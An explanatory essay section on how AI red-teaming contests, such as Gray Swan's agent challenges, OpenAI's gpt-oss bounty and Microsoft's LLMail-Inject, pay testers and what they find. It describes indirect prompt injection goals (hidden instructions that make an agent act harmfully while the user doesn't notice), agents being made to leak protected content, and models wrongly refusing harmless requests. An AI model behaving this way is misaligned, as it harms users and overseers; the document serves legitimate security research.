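Accurate reports also contribute to the shortage of checking time. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source software sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the curl team confirmed 5, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 weren't bugs at all, and 1 proposed a change that would have created the flaw it described. Most of the findings were accurate, but they concerned problems that no user had run into. Stenberg may withdraw from the service if this continues, even though it requires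 nothing from curl except the time to read the reports.

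## What live AI red-teaming contests pay for and what they get

Organisers of AI red-teaming contests avoid much of the checking that overwhelmed the curl team, because they usually decide beforehand what counts as a success. They put AI models in simulated settings, list the harmful actions testers should try to cause, and let software judge most of the results. The drawback is that testers mostly look for new ways to cause failures the organisers have already thought of.

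### Two contests on the same platform

Gray Swan ran two contests that produced unusually detailed figures. In one, the Agent Red Teaming Challenge of March and April 2025, testers tried to make 22 AI models break their rules in 44 scenarios (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sponsored the contest with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

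The three-week Indirect Prompt Injection Arena followed in late 2025, with 13 models. Testers had to hide instructions in material that an AI agent would read, get the agent to do something harmful, and usually keep the user from noticing. The figures for this contest come from Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
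|---|---|---|
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | about 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money per participant | about $86 | $86 |
| Prize money per attempt | 9.5 cents | 14.7 cents |
| Prize money per success | $2.77 | $4.63 |

Judging by the last two rows, the Arena's sponsors paid over 50% more for the same work. But neither attempts nor successes measure effort.

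### Why attempts and successes don't measure effort

An attempt can take seconds or hours, since a tester may spend an afternoon devising an attack and then paste it into one model after another. In the Arena, one person contributed a group of 63 near-identical attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. Most of the thinking presumably went into the first. The totals also depend on how the organiser counts. Dziemian and colleagues, for example, removed exact repeats.

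The success rate depends heavily on the target. In the 2025 challenge, testers succeeded once in 68 attempts against the most robust model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and once in 15 against the weakest, Llama 3.3 70B. In the Arena, the rate ranged from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 12. A tester who spends a week on the most robust model can therefore have fewer successes than one who spends an evening on the weakest.

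Hours would be a better measure of effort. At $20 an hour, testers' time in the 2025 challenge was worth more than the prize pool if the average attempt took more than 17 seconds. For the Arena, the threshold is 27 seconds. Attempts could easily have taken longer, since testers had to read the model's reply and decide what to change. If so, testers either put in more time than the prizes justified or valued something besides the cash.

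A developer may care more about how many different failures the testers found. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, the 2025 challenge had up to 968 combinations, and every model failed in every scenario. The average was roughly $177 and 64 successes per combination. The repeats have some value because a developer needs many examples to test a defence. The sponsoring labs received the full set of attacks, but Zou and colleagues kept only 4,700, about one in thirteen, for their public-facing benchmark.

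In the Arena, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, whereas models of bug bounties assume that each further bug is harder to find. But the Arena's total could have kept rising even after testers stopped finding new failures, because several people could succeed against the same model in the same scenario.

Both contests influenced how much effort testers made and where they spent it. The Arena's organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, and most models attracted between 130 and 160 testers, which matters to sponsors who want a fair comparison. NIST, the US standards agency, describes such contests as a way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack.

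### How the 2025 challenge divided its prizes

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* split the $171,800 five ways. New scenarios appeared in four weekly waves, and each tester could score only once for each combination of model and scenario.

| Prize money | What earned it |
|---|---|
| $86,000 | A high rank by number of successes, either in one wave (top 40 or top 60) or overall (top 100) |
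| $45,000 | Any success, in equal shares |
| $25,800 | Being first to succeed in every scenario of a wave against a given model ($300 each) |
| $10,000 | Being among the 20 testers who found the most harmless requests that models wrongly refused ($500 each) |
| $5,000 | Being among the first 50 newcomers to succeed ($100 each) |

The $45,000 for successes works like a lottery contest, except that the organiser divides the prize instead of drawing a winner. If successes rise in proportion to effort, the exponent on effort is 1, as in a plain lottery. If they rise only with the square root of effort, the exponent is ½, and equal testers put in half as much effort as they would in a plain lottery.

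Gray Swan paid only testers whose prizes totaled at least $100 and carried smaller amounts over to later contests. If 2,000 equal testers had split the $45,000, each would have earned $22.50 and received nothing at the time. The $100 minimum therefore acts as a minimum standard. Gray Swan (2025) reported that 161 people received cash.

The ranking prizes were steeper than the equal shares, but still fairly flat. The overall winner received $2,000 for coming first, only $1,000 more than the fifth-placed tester, and the next five received $500 each. The 90 people below them received $35,000 in total, or $389 each on average.

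The top five all had 924 successes, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. Since 924 is 21 times 44, they had probably succeeded in every combination that counted. This resembles the capped all-pay auction, except that speed decides ties instead of a coin toss, so the best testers competed on speed. To keep them searching, an organiser has to add targets or reward a second attack that works differently from the first.

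The $300 prizes were also races, and they paid the same for beating a robust model as for beating a weak one, which gave testers a reason to start with the weak models. The limit of one success per combination gave them a reason to move on to the robust models, because once they had beaten the weak ones, they could only add to their score with the robust ones. Testers made 110,089 attempts on the most robust model and 76,228 on the weakest, though part of the difference must be that the robust model took more tries to beat.

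The newcomers' prize was the only one that depended on who the tester was, and to award it the organiser only had to know whether the tester had succeeded in an earlier contest. It partly made up for the work of getting started. The top ten testers also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. These could be worth more than the money to testers who wanted such a job and nothing to the rest, so valuations probably differed a good deal.

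Counting all prizes, the top ten testers earned $53,712, or 31% of the pool, with about 14% of the successes. They earned about $6.00 per success, compared with $2.22 for everyone else. The highest earner, with $9,262, came fourth overall, so the final ranking mattered less than the other prizes.

### A few testers do most of the work

Dziemian and colleagues found that the 50 most active participants in the Arena, 11% of the total, accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts and 152 successes each, compared with 79 attempts and 2.5 successes for the other 414.

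The two shares are about equal, so the top 50 succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and had more successes mainly because they made more attempts. They may still have been more skilled if they spent more of their time on the robust models.

The lottery contest model predicts a similar concentration. Suppose the organiser divides the pool in proportion to effort, and the 464 testers' valuations of the whole pool are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. By the formula used earlier for A, B and C, only the 30 testers with the highest valuations would do any work, because a tester stays out when total effort exceeds their own valuation. In the Arena, the other testers did try, but most of them only briefly.

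In this example, total effort reaches about 94% of the highest valuation, compared with 39% for A, B and C. As in the all-pay auction, an organiser with many entrants loses little by not knowing their valuations.

In theory the organiser doesn't depend much on particular people either. If the ten keenest testers left, total effort would fall by only about 2%, because others would take their place. But those replacements would need the right skills. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the newest models, because attacking an agent takes much more technical preparation than fooling a chatbot. The company's Discord channel still has about 15,000 members, but keeping them engaged has taken a lot of work.

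In the model's terms, the cost of entry has risen. Gray Swan tries to lower it with year-round beginners' challenges on its relaunched platform. It also offers training certificates and a route into paid testing, which make taking part worth more.

Gray Swan selects people for its private contests, where vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models that lack their usual safeguards. It uses information about individuals to decide whom to trust, not to estimate how much they value a prize. On the public platform, selecting testers by CV could have excluded the most successful early tester, a lawyer from Melbourne.

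### Ladders, races and expert panels

Gray Swan's IPI Black contest, held in October and November 2026, had a $300,000 prize pool, seven and a half times the Arena's. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI developer Reflection sponsored the contest, which introduced new scenarios each week. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the targets were agents as companies deploy them. The report also lists six rounds of the smaller Arena between late 2025 and August 2026, so regular entrants have had many chances to learn how much a contest is worth to them.

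OpenAI offered $500,000 in August 2025 for flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download, although the headline in Gray Swan's *Latest News* mentions a "largest-ever prize pool". Testers could submit up to five previously undetected problems to a panel of expert judges. The limit removed the incentive to send in many small variations. Unlike a count of successes, a panel can also reward severity and originality directly. But testers can't tell exactly what the judges will prefer, and the more the verdict depends on taste, the less an extra hour of work improves their odds of winning.

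The organisers of GRT-2, an event at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, also used a panel. The event's 495 participants examined OLMo, an open language model, and earned bounties for showing that the model's published documentation needed correcting. This rule favoured people who built up systematic evidence, because a single bad answer doesn't prove much about a model's documentation.

A simpler design is to pay prizes by rank. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) offered the top four teams $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. Those teams could also help present the results at a conference. Each step up in rank was worth $1,000, so teams competing for fourth place had as much cash at stake as those competing for first. With a single $10,000 prize, a team that had fallen well behind would have had little reason to continue. The models of single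 and multiple prizes don't settle whether ranked prizes elicit more effort overall.

In November 2026 the security company Cato Networks offered $10,000 to each of the first three people to defeat its new tool for protecting AI agents, according to 商傳媒's *資安業者懸賞萬美元徵求駭客破解AI防護工具* (2026). The contest is a race to meet a fixed standard, so the company pays nothing if nobody defeats the tool and at most $30,000 otherwise. A tester who expects to finish first has less reason to search than under a single $30,000 prize, but the company may learn of up to three weaknesses if the winners exploit different ones.

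The bug-bounty platform huntr ran a $15,000 challenge with two leaderboards. One rewarded testers for using the shortest possible text to extract what an AI agent was supposed to protect. This encourages testers to spend effort shortening an attack that already works, which probably doesn't turn up new flaws. In August, CrowdStrike announced *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a $100,000 contest in the form of an online game. Anyone who can type can play, so getting started takes very little effort.

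Organisers disagree about automation. The 2025 challenge and the huntr contest both banned it, and huntr required testers to type every attack by hand. Gray Swan's platform now requires a person to be in charge of each AI agent. OpenAI plans an "AI-powered" security sprint with outside researchers, as Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*. A ban ensures that attempts take effort. If software could make attempts with almost no effort from testers, a prize for the number of successes would go largely to whoever bought the most computing.

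None of these rules depends on how much a particular tester values winning, and none offers one person the whole prize for a set amount of work, as the best contract with A would.

### Paying for novelty

One way to reduce duplicated work is to pay more for new attacks. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) tested this in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, using two preregistered experiments (they published their hypotheses and planned tests beforehand) with 521 and 554 people recruited online. The paper is an unfinished draft, with notes in place of some tables, and it gives hardly any effect sizes.

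Participants tried to make a small chatbot produce harassing messages. Software scored each reply for harm, from 0 to 1. It also scored novelty, by how far the reply's meaning was from that of the most similar earlier reply. The control group's pay depended only on harm:

reward = fixed payment + bonus × harm

The other group's pay depended on both scores:

reward = fixed payment + bonus × harm × novelty

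In the first experiment, the novelty multiplier ranged from 0 to 1, so a reply could earn no more than it would have in the control group. In the second, it ranged from 1 to 2, so a reply earned at least as much as it would have in the control group. For example, a reply with a harm score of 0.6 that was halfway up the novelty scale would earn 0.6 of the bonus in the control group, 0.3 under the first novelty formula and 0.9 under the second.

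The main test scored the best reply in each chat by multiplying its harm by its novelty. Participants paid for novelty scored lower than the control group in both experiments (p = 0.025 and p = 0.037). They were significantly worse at producing harmful replies, and their gain in novelty was not statistically significant.

Novelty pay did better in other comparisons. Across all replies, not just the best ones, it increased novelty in the second experiment. Among replies above a minimum level of harm, it increased novelty in both experiments, whatever minimum Rehse and colleagues set. Participants' prompts also became slightly more varied, but the chatbot's replies did not consistently become more varied.

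Efficiency, measured as harm times novelty per euro of bonus, was higher in the novelty group than in the control group in the first experiment, but lower in the second. This reversal follows largely from the bonus formulas. If both groups had produced exactly the reply in the example, the novelty group's reply would have cost half as much as the control group's under the first novelty formula and 50% more under the second. Rehse and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. The two groups sent about the same number of messages, so higher pay didn't visibly increase effort.

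Paying for two goals probably distracted participants who already found one hard enough. Most were probably beginners, working for about half an hour, and professionals might cope better. They could also learn from the novelty score only that a reply was unusual, not which areas nobody had explored. An organiser could pay for novelty only above a minimum level of harm, which fits the more favourable results. Or it could publish new targets every week, as Gray Swan did in 2025, which spreads testers out without asking them to judge what is new.

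### Changing the instructions and not the pay

Publishing targets is a form of instruction, and the wording of instructions can also affect what testers find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (November 2026) tested this in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, using an AI model as the attacker. They took instructions from five real red-teaming exercises, including ones by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. The attacker produced 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions and tried them on five models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

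| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm described broadly / in some detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without examples / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm / with one | 18.7% / 15.1% |

Nobody was paid in these simulations, and the attacker and its method stayed the same, so none of these can explain the differences. Feffer and colleagues found that changing the kind of harm named in the instructions mattered nearly as much as changing the model under attack. The general pattern held when they repeated the work with a stronger AI model.

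The result for examples looks the most useful to an organiser. Success was about 50% more common with examples than without, a larger difference than the 37% rise in bugs after Google increased its rewards, and examples cost almost nothing to write. But this is also one of the less certain results, because each of the five original texts either had examples or didn't, so some other difference between the texts may be responsible. The result for level of detail is more certain, because the researchers varied the detail within every text, but the effect is small.

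People may respond to instructions differently from AI attackers. An AI attacker makes as many attempts as it is programmed to make, while a human tester can quit after reading discouraging instructions. Vague instructions could also put off beginners who don't know where to start, even if they leave experts free to use their own ideas. The 2025 challenge and the Arena gave testers different tasks and instructions, which may explain part of the gap between $2.77 and $4.63 per success.
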